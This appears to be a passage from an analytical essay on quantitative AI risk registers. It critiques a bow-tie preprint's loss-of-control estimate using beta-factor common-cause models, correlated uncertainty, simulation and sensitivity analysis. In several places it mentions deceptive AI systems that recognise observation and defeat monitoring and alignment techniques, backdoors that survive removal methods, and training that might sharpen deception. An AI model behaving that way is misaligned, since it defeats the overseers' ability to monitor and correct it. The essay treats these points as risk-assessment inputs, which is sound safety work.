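The first three methods are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, and they share five of the seven weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because dangerous generalisation is the only weakness that could defeat both. Dung and Mai consider the two methods left out of the table less exposed to the shared weaknesses but much more expensive. One is a system that answers questions without pursuing goals ("Scientist AI"), and the other is a scheme in which people split hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems. Their judgement of the second is unclear, because they write that it may be prone to deception and collusion but mark it in their own table as prone to neither.

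Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it contains no probabilities. Two methods that share a weakness will rarely fail together if the condition that makes both fail is rare. But Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which three standard methods, including human feedback and training on adversarial examples, all failed to remove the same "backdoor", a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave.

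In a register, the threat itself is sometimes what puts several mitigations at risk of failing together. On the preprint's deceptive alignment path, the barriers have to act only if a system is already deceptive, which is when Dung and Mai expect human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training to be at risk. Yet the preprint gives alignment techniques the same failure probability, 0.45, on this path as on two others, and notes that the value reflects current techniques such as human feedback. Listing the three methods as separate barriers would make the estimate worse. At 0.45 each, they would appear to fail together only 0.45³ = 9% of the time, even though they mostly provide the same protection.

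### The beta factor

Engineers often estimate the effect of common causes with a single number, β (beta), the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. The safety standard IEC 61508 suggests this model. If two identical valves each fail with probability 0.01 and β is 0.1, a common cause disables both with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Separate faults disable both with probability about 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00008. The total is about 0.0011, nearly all of it from the common cause, and is about eleven times the 0.0001 expected if the valves failed independently.

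AI barriers fail much more often, so the formula needs a small correction for cases in which a separate fault would have occurred anyway. If c is the probability of the common cause, two barriers both fail with probability

c + (p₁ − c) × (p₂ − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Take the preprint's monitoring (0.50) and alignment techniques (0.45) against a deceptive system. Their common cause might be that the system recognises when people are observing it. Their failure probabilities differ, so the assessor can apply β to the smaller one. With β = 0.2, c is 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, and the chance that both fail is

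0.09 + 0.41 × 0.36 ÷ 0.91 = 0.25

Assuming independence would give 0.225. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β. Its last column applies the same method to all the barriers on each of the preprint's paths and adds the results.

| β | Two valves (0.01 each) | Monitoring and alignment techniques | Total chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.225 | 12.4% |
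| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.238 | 14.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.0021 | 0.252 | 16.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.305 | 22.8% |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.450 | 37.7% |

A β of 0.2 is enough to push the total above the top of the preprint's published interval. Even so, common causes can at most double the AI barriers' probability of failure, while they can make the pair of valves up to 100 times as likely to fail. The effect on the AI barriers is smaller because two weak barriers give little protection even when they fail independently. Common causes will matter more if AI safeguards become more reliable.

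Dung and Mai give an extreme example in which ten methods each fail with probability 0.1. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, and once in ten if they always failed together. Adding a common cause of failure with a probability of only 0.01 to the independent case raises the joint failure probability to about 0.01, and an eleventh method with the same vulnerability wouldn't lower it.

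The model is crude. As *Common Cause Failure Models*, by the software company PTC, explains, it assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, never only some of them. But a deceptive AI system, for example, might defeat monitoring and alignment techniques without affecting limits on computing power. The more detailed alpha model gives separate probabilities to exactly two failures, exactly three, and so on. Nuclear engineers can estimate these from operating records, but nobody has comparable records for AI, where even a single β is a guess. An assessor can at least try several values of β, as in the table, and see which ones change her conclusion.

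### One mitigation on several paths

Touzet and colleagues recommend looking for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the unwanted event. Each path in the preprint is one such combination, made up of a threat and the failure of all its barriers. Scalable alignment techniques and limits on computing power each appear in three of these combinations, and monitoring and international governance each appear in two.

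If limits on computing power mean one global regime, it can't work for power-seeking systems and fail for self-improving ones. If it fails, all three paths that depend on it become more dangerous. The table assumes that the limits either work on all their paths or fail on all of them. It assumes the same of the alignment techniques and treats everything else as independent.

| Limits on computing power | Alignment techniques | Chance of this combination | Sum of the six paths |
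|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 33% | 2.5% |
| Fail | Work | 22% | 12.9% |
| Work | Fail | 27% | 11.8% |
| Fail | Fail | 18% | 31.2% |

The weighted average is still 12.4%, so sharing barriers between paths doesn't change the preprint's total. But the worst case is twelve times the best, which can't be seen from the total. A government deciding whether to invest in enforcing the limits would learn more from the four rows than from their average.

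Some mitigations also appear on both sides of the bow-tie, where the repetition does affect the result. International governance is a preventive barrier against power-seeking and misuse, with a failure probability of 0.55, and a limiting barrier against human disempowerment or extinction, with a failure probability of 0.50. The limiting barriers act only after control is lost, so on those two paths governance has already failed once. If the same institutions are involved both times, a second failure is close to certain. The three limiting barriers would then fail together with probability 0.70 × 0.65 × 1 = 0.46, twice the preprint's 0.23. The 0.50 would be defensible if an emergency brought different institutions or powers into play, but the preprint would need to specify which.

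### Adding the paths

Adding the six path probabilities gives the chance of losing control only if, as the preprint's authors assume, no two paths can lead there together. If the paths are independent instead, the chance that at least one leads to loss of control is 1 minus the chance that none does:

1 − (0.9838 × 0.9802 × 0.9730 × 0.9852 × 0.9782 × 0.9753) = 0.118

The difference between 11.8% and 12.4% is small because two unlikely paths rarely succeed together, but it grows as the probabilities rise. If failures within each path coincide as far as possible, adding the paths' probabilities gives 37.7%, while treating the paths as independent gives 32.3%. Before any barrier acts, the base probabilities of the six threats add up to 89%, but the chance that at least one arises is 62% if they are independent.

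Neither assumption describes the threats well. A deceptive system might also seek power and disable its own off switch, and the same disaster would then appear in three rows of the register. The more the paths overlap, the further the true chance of losing control falls below the sum, although it can't be lower than the chance for the most likely single path, which is 2.7% if the barriers are independent. However much the paths overlap, the sum is the average number of paths along which control is lost.

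Dependence therefore raises the risk when barriers on one path fail together, but lowers the chance of at least one loss of control when paths succeed together. An assessor can't assume that the errors from ignoring these two effects cancel out. With the preprint's numbers, barriers failing together could triple the total risk, whereas treating the paths as independent instead of adding their probabilities lowers it by about 5%.

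### What an extra layer is still worth

A second safeguard still adds protection unless it fails every time the first one does. The imaginary company's reviewer misses 60% of the 20 attacks that get past the filter, twice her usual rate, but she stops the other eight.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 study in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program and made many of the same mistakes. This time AI coding agents wrote 48 versions, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Two or more versions failed on the same test only 429 times in a million tests, but about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from especially difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

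Even so, when the researchers grouped the versions in threes and let the majority decide, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. More than two thirds of the groups had no failures. If the failures had been independent, an average group would have failed about 0.3 times (calculated from the expected 115). Voting therefore cut failures about threefold, rather than the more than thousandfold expected under independence. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to use three versions but would have greatly overestimated how much they helped.

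The best safeguard to add isn't always the one with the lowest failure probability, because the gain depends on how much its failures overlap with those of existing safeguards. Suppose the first monitor misses 20% of attacks. A similar second monitor misses 10%, but the first monitor misses all of those too, so 10% get through both. A check that misses 30% independently of the first monitor would let through 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. Dung and Mai reach the same conclusion about research, and would often favour a method with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in familiar ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the point to companies that use similar models to write software, defend it and attack it in search of faults, and warns of defects that none of the three is well placed to detect.

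Adding a mitigation can occasionally weaken the others. Dung and Mai note that using representation engineering during training might teach a system to deceive more effectively, which would make it harder for monitors to catch. The assessor would then have to estimate the monitors' failure probability again.

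## Carrying the uncertainty through to the residual risk

Once an assessor has decided how the mitigations on a path combine, she can calculate the residual risk. If her inputs are ranges, the result needs a range too. Morgan and Henrion devote a chapter of their 1990 book to this step, which they call propagation. The methods differ mainly in how much work they take and how much the assessor learns from them.

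Malicious misuse, the shortest path in the bow-tie preprint, is small enough to try several of them by hand. Its base probability is most likely 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15). Access control fails with probability 0.45 (0.35 to 0.55) and international governance with probability 0.55 (0.45 to 0.65). Multiplying the middle values gives 0.10 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.02475, or about 2.5%.

### The variance approximation

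The quickest method needs only a calculator. It starts from each input's standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the mean. A symmetrical triangular distribution that reaches a distance w either side of its peak has a standard deviation of w ÷ √6, which is 0.0204 for the base probability and 0.0408 for each barrier. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. For a result y that depends on independent inputs x₁, x₂ and so on,

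Var(y) ≈ (∂y/∂x₁)² Var(x₁) + (∂y/∂x₂)² Var(x₂) + …

Each ∂y/∂x is the amount by which the result changes per unit of change in that input. For a product, the formula simplifies. If s is a standard deviation, then

(s ÷ y)² ≈ (s₁ ÷ x₁)² + (s₂ ÷ x₂)² + (s₃ ÷ x₃)²

For the misuse path, the three terms are 0.0417, 0.0082 and 0.0055, which add up to 0.0554. The square root is 0.235, so the standard deviation is 0.235 × 2.475% = 0.58 percentage points. The base probability accounts for 75% of the variance, so better evidence about governance would barely reduce the uncertainty.

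The formula approximates the calculation as a straight line near the middle values. This adds almost no error here, where the exact standard deviation is 0.59 points. The error grows when ranges are wide relative to the values, as with a failure probability that could be anywhere from 0.001 to 1. The method also gives only a standard deviation, so an assessor who wants an interval has to assume the shape of the distribution. A bell curve would give a 90% interval of 1.5% to 3.4%.

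### A probability tree

A tree replaces each distribution with a few values and works through every combination. The simplest version uses two equally likely values for each input, one standard deviation below and above the mean. Rounded, these are 0.08 and 0.12 for the base probability, 0.41 and 0.49 for access control, and 0.51 and 0.59 for governance. The eight combinations give results from 0.08 × 0.41 × 0.51 = 1.7% to 0.12 × 0.49 × 0.59 = 3.5%. Their average is 2.475%, and their standard deviation is 0.57 points.

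Trees handle dependence easily because the values on a later branch can depend on which earlier branch was taken. Suppose governments that neglect licensing also neglect treaties, so 0.49 is always paired with 0.59 and 0.41 with 0.51. Four combinations remain, and the standard deviation rises to 0.64 points. A tree also suits separate scenarios, such as a treaty that governments either adopt or reject.

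The method becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The preprint's left side has 23 inputs (six base probabilities and 17 barrier entries). With three values for each input, a tree would need 3²³ combinations, or about 94 billion.

### Monte Carlo simulation and Latin hypercube sampling

A Monte Carlo simulation samples the combinations instead of listing them. For each input, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and finds the value below which that share of the distribution lies. If it picks 0.20, 0.70 and 0.50 for the misuse path, the inputs are 0.082, 0.473 and 0.550, and their product is 2.1%. After many runs, the 90% interval settles at about 1.6% to 3.5%. Both ends are slightly higher than the bell curve's because the product's distribution has a longer upper tail.

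TU Delft's *Monte Carlo simulations for uncertainty propagation* recommends Monte Carlo simulation when a model is highly non-linear, when its inputs don't follow a bell curve, or when someone needs the full distribution of the result. Most AI risk registers meet at least one of these conditions, and a spreadsheet can run the simulation in seconds.

Plain random draws can be uneven. In ten runs, there is a 35% chance that none of the base probabilities comes from the lowest tenth of the distribution, between 0.050 and 0.072. Latin hypercube sampling prevents this by cutting each distribution into as many equally probable slices as there are runs and drawing one value from each slice. It then pairs the values of the different inputs. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, the pairing can either keep the inputs independent or give them a chosen correlation, and the method needs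 fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo for the same accuracy.

The saving from Latin hypercube sampling varies. Lumina, which sells the modelling software Analytica, estimated the mean of a single bell curve from 100 draws and found that plain sampling had 20 times the error of Latin hypercube sampling. For whole models, Analytica's *Selecting the Sample Size* says only that the method often converges "a little faster". The method is worth using when each run takes minutes or hours. If a register only needs multiplication and addition, runs are quick and the assessor can do more of them instead.

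### How many runs are enough

The required number of runs depends on what the assessor wants to know. To estimate the pth percentile to within Δ with 95% confidence, Analytica gives the formula

runs = p × (1 − p) × (2 ÷ Δ)²

An analyst needs 0.9 × 0.1 × (2 ÷ 0.05)² = 144 runs to place the 90th percentile between the 85th and the 95th, and 10,000 runs to place the median within one percentile either way. The formula works for any shape of distribution, so she can choose the number of runs before she starts.

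If she needs only a cautious upper limit, as few as 59 runs can be enough, as Jyrkama and Pandey show in *Uncertainty, Sample Size and the 95/95 Tolerance Limit*. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so she can be 95% confident that the highest result exceeds that percentile.

The preprint's 1,000 runs were ample for estimating the mean total, with a sampling error of about 0.07 percentage points. A hundred times as many runs would cut this error tenfold, but every run would still draw the failure probability of global limits on computing power from between 0.30 and 0.50, whether or not that range is right. More runs only bring the simulated answer closer to the exact answer to the same calculation, and that exact answer already includes any ignorance about the inputs. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026)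 warns that people may mistake the apparent precision of probabilistic estimates for accuracy, particularly when the uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge.

### Why the preprint's interval is so narrow

The preprint presents its narrow 90% interval, 11.3% to 14.4%, as a sign of consistent and robust results, but the interval is narrow mostly because each run draws every input independently.

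On each of the six paths, the standard deviation is between 20% and 24% of the path's mean. If the paths are independent, their variances add, and the total has a mean of 12.9% and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, or 9% of the mean. The relative spread is smaller because in a typical run some inputs are too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancel. With 23 independent inputs of similar influence, the spread is about √23 (nearly five) times smaller than if they all erred together.

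An assessor could narrow the interval further without learning anything. If she split each threat into two independent halves with the same relative ranges, the mean would stay at 12.9%, but the standard deviation would fall from 1.1 points to 0.8.

At the opposite extreme, an assessor who is too optimistic about one barrier is equally too optimistic about the other barriers and the threats. The bounds for this case come from setting every input to its 5th percentile and then every input to its 95th. For a barrier with a most likely value of 0.60, these are 0.53 and 0.67. The six paths then add up to 6.4% and 23.5%, an interval more than five times as wide as the published one.

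Between the extremes, the assessor can choose a correlation r, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. In each run, she draws one number z₀ from a standard bell curve for all the inputs, and another number eᵢ for each input separately. She combines them as

zᵢ = √r × z₀ + √(1 − r) × eᵢ

and uses the percentile of zᵢ to look up that input's value. The table gives the results for the preprint's published ranges. The intervals for correlations of 0.2 and 0.5 are approximations based on the variance formula.

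| How the estimates err | Standard deviation (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 1.1 | 11.1% to 14.8% |
| With a correlation of 0.2 | 2.5 | About 9% to 17% |
| With a correlation of 0.5 | 3.7 | About 8% to 20% |
| All together | 5.2 | 6.4% to 23.5% |

Setting every input to its lowest or highest value gives 4.3% or 30.1%, respectively. These are the limits the preprint's ranges allow, and they have no probability attached.

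The published interval is slightly narrower than even the one in the first row. The difference is larger than sampling error from 1,000 runs would normally produce, so the simulation may not match the published table exactly, but this matters little compared with the choice between the rows.

The lower rows are more plausible for this preprint. The same authors chose all 23 values, drawing on the same few sources. If the rating "medium" in their notes should have meant 0.60 instead of 0.50, every barrier with that rating is wrong in the same direction. Nearly all the estimates also depend on how capable AI will become by 2070. An assessor who underestimates this will probably set the base probabilities too low and overrate all of containment, monitoring and shutdown switches.

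Assuming perfect correlation goes too far, since someone can be wrong about treaties and right about monitoring. Some errors may even offset each other, as when a safety researcher exaggerates both the danger and the value of her own field's remedies. But even a correlation of 0.2 more than doubles the standard deviation calculated under independence. With one group of authors and so few sources, roughly 8% to 20% is a fairer interval than 11% to 14%, and even that interval relies on the preprint's narrow range for each input.

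### Drawing a shared quantity once

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981), George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan pointed out that analysts who are uncertain about one valve's failure probability are equally uncertain about an identical valve's. If they use the same data for both valves, they should draw one failure probability in each simulation run and use it for both.

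Suppose the data leave two equally likely values for a valve's failure probability, 0.001 and 0.019. The valves are identical, so the same value applies to both, and the average probability that both fail is (0.001² + 0.019²) ÷ 2 = 0.000181. If the simulation instead draws a separate value for each valve, it multiplies the average failure probability by itself and gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The correct figure is 81% higher. The difference between the two is the variance of the failure probability, a special case of the covariance that arose in pooling experts' answers.

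Engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. It differs from a common-cause failure because it links only the analyst's errors about the valves, and the valves themselves may still fail independently. A risk register may need corrections for both.

EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the American electricity industry's research institute, covers the state-of-knowledge correlation in its advice on when not to use a single-figure calculation. In nuclear assessments, ignoring the correlation can make the estimated average risk too low, although the effect on a plant's total is often small.

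Correlation raises the average joint failure probability less for AI barriers, because their individual failure probabilities are high compared with the stated ranges. For two barriers that share a value of 0.60, give or take 0.10, the average rises only from 0.360 to 0.362. Correlation affects the width of the interval much more.

The preprint's simulation draws a separate value for each path a barrier appears on, so in a single run the same treaty can be strong against power-seeking AI and weak against misuse. Drawing one value per barrier in each run reduces the 23 inputs to 17. The mean residual risk stays at 12.9% because no path contains the same barrier twice, but the standard deviation rises from 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points and the 90% interval widens to about 10.7% to 15.2%.

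The assessor should also correlate judgements that are related but not identical, such as those about corrigibility training and alignment techniques, which both depend on how well training shapes an AI system's goals. If a panel supplied the numbers, drawing one expert for each run already does this. Otherwise, she can use the shared number z₀ from the formula above, perhaps with one for technical barriers and another for political ones.

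The variance approximation can also include correlations by adding a term for each pair of related inputs. *Uncertainty analysis of reactor safety systems with statistically correlated failure data* (1985) describes a more accurate version for fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how component failures lead to an accident. An AI risk assessor who has no data on the correlations can try several values, as in the table, and report how much the interval changes.

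### Which inputs matter most

Sensitivity analysis measures how the result depends on each input. The most common display is a tornado chart. For each input, the analyst calculates the result at the input's low and high values, keeping the other inputs fixed, and draws a bar between the two results. She sorts the bars with the longest at the top, which gives the chart the tornado shape it is named after.

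The base probabilities come first in the preprint's chart, which covers only five groups of inputs and omits several barriers. The next table repeats the calculation from the preprint's published ranges, starting from the mean total of 12.9%, and adds three groups that the preprint did not test.

| Group of inputs | Total at low values | Total at high values | In the authors' chart? |
|---|---|---|---|
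| All 17 barrier entries | 6.9% | 21.6% | No |
| All six base probabilities | 8.2% | 18.0% | Yes |
| Limits on computing power | 11.4% | 14.4% | No |
| Scalable alignment techniques | 11.5% | 14.3% | Yes |
| Interpretability and monitoring (preventive barriers) | 12.0% | 13.8% | No |
| International governance (preventive barriers) | 12.1% | 13.7% | Yes |
| Hardware failsafe and kill switches | 12.2% | 13.7% | Yes |
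| Access control and licensing | 12.3% | 13.4% | Yes |

Limits on computing power affect the result slightly more than alignment techniques do, so the most influential single barrier is missing from the published chart. Which factor ranks first also depends on how the factors are grouped. The authors varied all six threats at once but varied the barriers in small groups. When all the barriers vary together, they have more influence than the threats. A government that read the original chart might decide to study the threats first, even though a different choice of groups could have reversed the order.

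Changing one input at a time also misses how the inputs interact. On the misuse path, setting the base probability, access control and governance to their high values one at a time adds 1.24, 0.55 and 0.45 percentage points respectively. Added together, these increases would raise the risk from 2.5% to 4.7%. Setting all three high at once gives 0.15 × 0.55 × 0.65 = 5.4%, because each high value increases the effect of the others.

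A bar's length depends on the input's range as well as the input itself. If the assessor has given a barrier too narrow a range, its bar will be short, and other inputs will look more worth investigating. The preprint gives every barrier a range of the same width, so its chart can't show which barriers the authors know least about.

Rank correlation compares each input with the result while all the inputs vary at once. After a simulation, the computer ranks the runs from lowest to highest by one input and again by the result, then measures how closely the two orders agree. A coefficient of 1 means the orders match exactly, and 0 means the input and the result have no overall tendency to rise or fall together. On the misuse path, the coefficients are roughly 0.86 for the base probability, 0.38 for access control and 0.31 for governance.

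Rank correlation can also mislead. If a lenient filter lets attacks through and a very strict one drives users to an unprotected rival, risk is high at both ends of the scale. The rank correlation between strictness and risk could then be zero even though strictness matters a great deal. A scatterplot of the runs would show the U shape. If the assessor has correlated her inputs, an unimportant input may score highly just because it moves with an important one.

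A more thorough method, Sobol' variance decomposition, divides the variance of the result among the inputs and their combinations. Helton and Davis (2002) review it in *Latin Hypercube Sampling and the Propagation of Uncertainty*. For the misuse path, 74% of the variance comes from the base probability, 15% from access control, 10% from governance and 1% from combinations. A tornado chart is therefore good enough for this small product with narrow ranges. In a larger model with wide ranges, the share from combinations can be substantial.

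### Doubt about the model itself

Every method so far takes the structure of the calculation as given. Murray and colleagues specify that the experts' intervals in SaferAI's elicitation reflect their uncertainty "within the bounds of the model". If the model leaves out a route to harm or connects the steps wrongly, the total could be far off even if every expert gives an excellent range.

One example is the number of times a threat meets its barriers. The preprint gives deceptive alignment a 20% chance of arising by 2070 and multiplies this by the 13.5% chance that all three barriers fail. That calculation fits a single deceptive system, but technology that can produce one may produce ten. If ten arise and each faces the barriers independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.865¹⁰ = 77%, so the path's contribution rises from 2.7% to 15.3%. The total chance of losing control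 rises from 12.4% to about 25%, which is outside the published interval, even though every input keeps its original most likely value.

Assuming ten independent systems may also be wrong. If they are copies of one model, the barriers may stop all of them or none, and the original multiplication would be nearly right. Widening the barriers' ranges can't represent this disagreement about whether the systems are independent.

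The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles three kinds of uncertainty separately in its guidance for nuclear plants. Analysts propagate uncertainty about input values through the model. They examine uncertainty about the model itself with sensitivity studies, replacing one assumption with another to see whether the decision would change. For hazards that the model leaves out, they use rough screening calculations to judge whether the omission matters.

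An AI risk assessor can copy all three steps. The last is difficult when nobody knows what is missing, but she can at least state how complete she thinks her list is. If she thinks the preprint's six threats cover four fifths of the risk, the total becomes 12.9% ÷ 0.8 = 16.1%. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer for unforeseen ways AI could cause harm. The size of that buffer is a judgement, so she should record it on its own line in the register.

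When several structures are plausible, she should calculate the result for each. She could also take a weighted average. If she gave equal weight to there being one deceptive system and there being ten, the preprint's total would be about 19%. The average is useful if a decision needs a single number, but it hides a disagreement that research might settle, so she should report the separate results with it. Using weights also means assuming that one of the listed structures is right.

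### Multiplying uncertain stages

The probabilities of Carlsmith's six steps multiply to about 5%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

Multiplying the probabilities doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But the probabilities are hard to estimate. To judge the fifth step, people have to imagine that the first four have happened, including more than a trillion dollars of damage by AI systems, and ask what they would then believe. Someone who answers from today's point of view will tend to give probabilities that are too low.

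Splitting a story into more steps makes this worse, because ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith's steps also describe only one route to disaster, and any other route would add to the total probability. But a story that sounds convincing as a whole may contain a weak step that people notice only when they have to give it a probability. The steps are useful because critics can dispute them one by one, but multiplying them is only one way to reach the overall estimate.

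The six numbers are themselves uncertain, so the mean of the result differs from its median. In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Froolow replaced Carlsmith's single values with distributions based on survey answers and ran a simulation. The approach came from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used it to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy. Froolow's headline figure for the risk of catastrophe, about 1.6%, described a typical simulated result, and the arithmetic mean was much higher.

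A simplified version shows how the two differ. Suppose each of six stages has a probability of 0.30 or 0.90, both equally likely, so the average is 0.60. If the stages vary independently, there are 64 equally likely combinations.

| Stages at 0.90 | Combinations out of 64 | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 15 | 5.9% |
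| 5 | 6 | 17.7% |
| 6 | 1 | 53.1% |

The median residual risk is 2.0%, but the mean is 0.60⁶ = 4.7%, because the risk is small in most combinations and very large in a few. The seven combinations in the last two rows, out of 64 in total, account for more than half of the mean.

Froolow's essay makes a good case that a single average hides this pattern. If we probably live in a low-risk world but might live in a high-risk one, it would be valuable to find out which. The main objection is that the typical value isn't the probability of catastrophe. If 64 planets each faced one of the combinations in the table, an average of about three, or 4.7%, would suffer a catastrophe. Someone who doesn't know which planet she is on should therefore use the mean. Quoting the typical value of 2.0% would leave out most of the danger, which comes from the combinations where nearly every stage is likely.

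Dependence between estimates also matters here, because people who give a high probability to one stage often do the same for others. If a simulation mixes different people's answers, extreme combinations become rare. If the stages in the simplified example are either all 0.30 or all 0.90, the mean rises from 4.7% to 27%, although the average for each stage is still 0.60.

Froolow also kept Carlsmith's six steps, so the essay's distributions cover uncertainty about the numbers but not about the structure. The bow-tie preprint also leaves out structural uncertainty, but its mean and median hardly differ, at 12.9% and 12.8%. Its input ranges are so narrow that no run can come close to the last row of the table.

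## Reporting the score, deciding with it and revising it

A simulation produces thousands of results for each threat, but a register usually has one cell for them. If the assessor enters only the average, readers can't tell a well-tested estimate from a guess.

### What goes back into the register

The imaginary company's register lists a 0.30 annual probability that a customer tries to write malicious software and a 0.20 probability that the filter meant to stop this fails. Suppose the 0.20 was an engineer's hunch and nobody has tested the filter. The assessor replaces it with a wide beta distribution (a = 2, b = 2), with a mean of 0.50 and a 90% interval from 0.14 to 0.86. She treats the 0.30 as known to simplify the arithmetic. The company's board tolerates a residual probability of at most 0.06 a year. Her new entry has five parts.

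| What she records | Entry |
|---|---|
| Central value | 0.15 a year (mean) |
| 90% interval | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| Provenance | Assessor's judgement; no tests so far |
| Main assumption | Each customer makes one serious attempt. With repeated attempts, the risk is higher |
| Chance that the residual risk exceeds 0.06 | 90% |

The residual probability exceeds the limit of 0.06 if the filter fails more than 0.06 ÷ 0.30 = 20% of the time, and 90% of her distribution lies above 20%. The board could misread the 90% as the chance of harm, which is 15%. The 90% is her confidence that the true risk is above the limit.

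The main assumption should be the one that would change the result most if it were wrong, and the entry should give the result without it where possible. For the bow-tie preprint, the main assumption is that the barriers are independent, because without it the total could be as high as 37.7%. A list of 20 assumptions in an appendix is less useful, since few decision makers will work out which one matters.

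The board should choose its limit before it sees the score. Ziosi and colleagues place this step in the planning stage, before any analysis. A company that sets the limit afterwards can always find one that its product meets. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise argues that the decision maker's preferences should affect only the decision about what to do, not the estimates of the risk. She adds that the average loss isn't enough for a decision maker who gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. A 4% chance of losing $100 million and a 0.04% chance of losing $10 billion both have an average loss of $4 million, but perhaps only the second could bankrupt the company.

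Sometimes the width of the interval doesn't affect whether a score meets a limit. The preprint compares its 12.8% with a limit of one in a million, which it says US and Canadian government departments usually use. The lowest total that its input ranges allow is 4.3%, or 43,000 times that limit, so anyone who accepts the limit and the ranges would conclude that the total is too high, however wide the interval.

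### Showing uncertainty to people who aren't statisticians

*Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People* (Ibrekk and Morgan, 1987) tested nine kinds of graphical display of an uncertain quantity on well-educated people with little or no technical background. Participants used the displays to estimate the quantity's mean, the chance that it exceeded a given value, and the chance that it lay between two values.

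Different displays worked best for different questions. People with rusty knowledge of statistics did no better than the others, and even those with good basic knowledge did worse than the researchers would have liked. So a company can't assume its board will read a chart correctly just because some members once took a statistics course.

One of the displays was a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the quantity is no higher than each value on the scale, so it suits comparing a risk with a limit. For the untested filter, the curve is at 10% at the limit of 0.06, so the chance of exceeding the limit is 90%. But when participants saw only this curve, some made severe errors in estimating the mean, which can't be read directly from it. Ibrekk and Morgan provisionally advised showing it with a density curve, whose height indicates how probable each value is. Both curves should use the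 same horizontal scale and have the mean marked.

Later designs rely more on counting. Scientific American (2019) explains that people may understand "three out of 10" more easily than "30 percent", and describes the quantile dot plot, which shows a distribution as a small number of separate cases. The assessor could draw 20 dots along the scale of residual risk, each standing for a 5% chance, and mark the tolerated level with a line. For the untested filter, 18 of the 20 dots would lie beyond the line. A violin plot, which is wider where values are more probable, shows more detail but depends on how well readers judge differences in width.

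A chart of one distribution still leaves out doubts about the model. In Morgan and Henrion's chapter *The Graphic Communication of Uncertainty*, the aims include showing which assumptions are critical and how much plausible alternatives would change the conclusions. The preprint's histogram shows a narrow bell around 12.8%. A chart with three marks would be more useful to a government: 12.4% if the barriers are independent, 16.2% if they share a modest common cause of failure (β = 0.2), and 37.7% if their failures coincide as far as possible.

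### The expected severity of 1.85

The preprint's expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 already includes the small chance of losing control, although the preprint presents it as the severity to expect after control is lost. The next table shows the calculation before that chance is applied, using the most likely values. The second column gives the chance that all the limiting barriers fail once control is lost.

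| Consequence | Chance after loss of control | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.2250 | 8 | 1.800 |
| Societal and economic breakdown | 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.2750 | 7 | 1.925 |
| Resource shortages | 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.2250 | 8 | 1.800 |
| Lock-in of non-human values | 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.3900 | 9 | 3.510 |
| Disempowerment or extinction | 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.2275 | 10 | 2.275 |
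| Cascading catastrophes | 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.2750 | 10 | 2.750 |
| Sum | 1.6175 | | 14.060 |

Multiplying the sum (14.06) by the simulated mean chance of losing control (0.129) gives 1.81, close to the published 1.85. The published figure therefore averages over all futures, including the roughly 87% in which people keep control and severity counts as zero.

The 14.06 isn't a usable score either. The chances in the second column add up to about 1.6, so a loss of control leads to more than one consequence on average. A future with both extinction and collapsed infrastructure would score 18 on a 10-point scale.

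Scoring each future by its worst consequence is one way to keep the result on the severity scale. If the six consequences are independent, the average worst severity after a loss of control is about 7.9. It falls to 3.8 if they overlap as much as possible and rises to 9.4 if they overlap as little as possible. Even the lowest figure is about twice the published 1.85. All three averages still rely on the steps of the severity scale being equal, a weakness they share with risk matrices.

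Reporting two probabilities would be clearer than reporting a score of "1.85 out of 10", from which a reader can't infer the chance of a severe outcome. By the preprint's numbers, there is a 12.4% chance of losing control by 2070. If that happens, and the consequences are independent, there is a 44% chance of at least one consequence with a severity of 10. Multiplying the two gives about a 5.5% chance of both losing control and suffering such a consequence.

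The claim that the barriers prevent about 75% of the potential harm is better supported. Without limiting barriers, the six severities would add up to 52, and the barriers reduce this to 14.06, a cut of 73%. But in this model a barrier either prevents a consequence completely or leaves its severity unchanged, so the barriers make catastrophes less frequent but no less severe when they happen.

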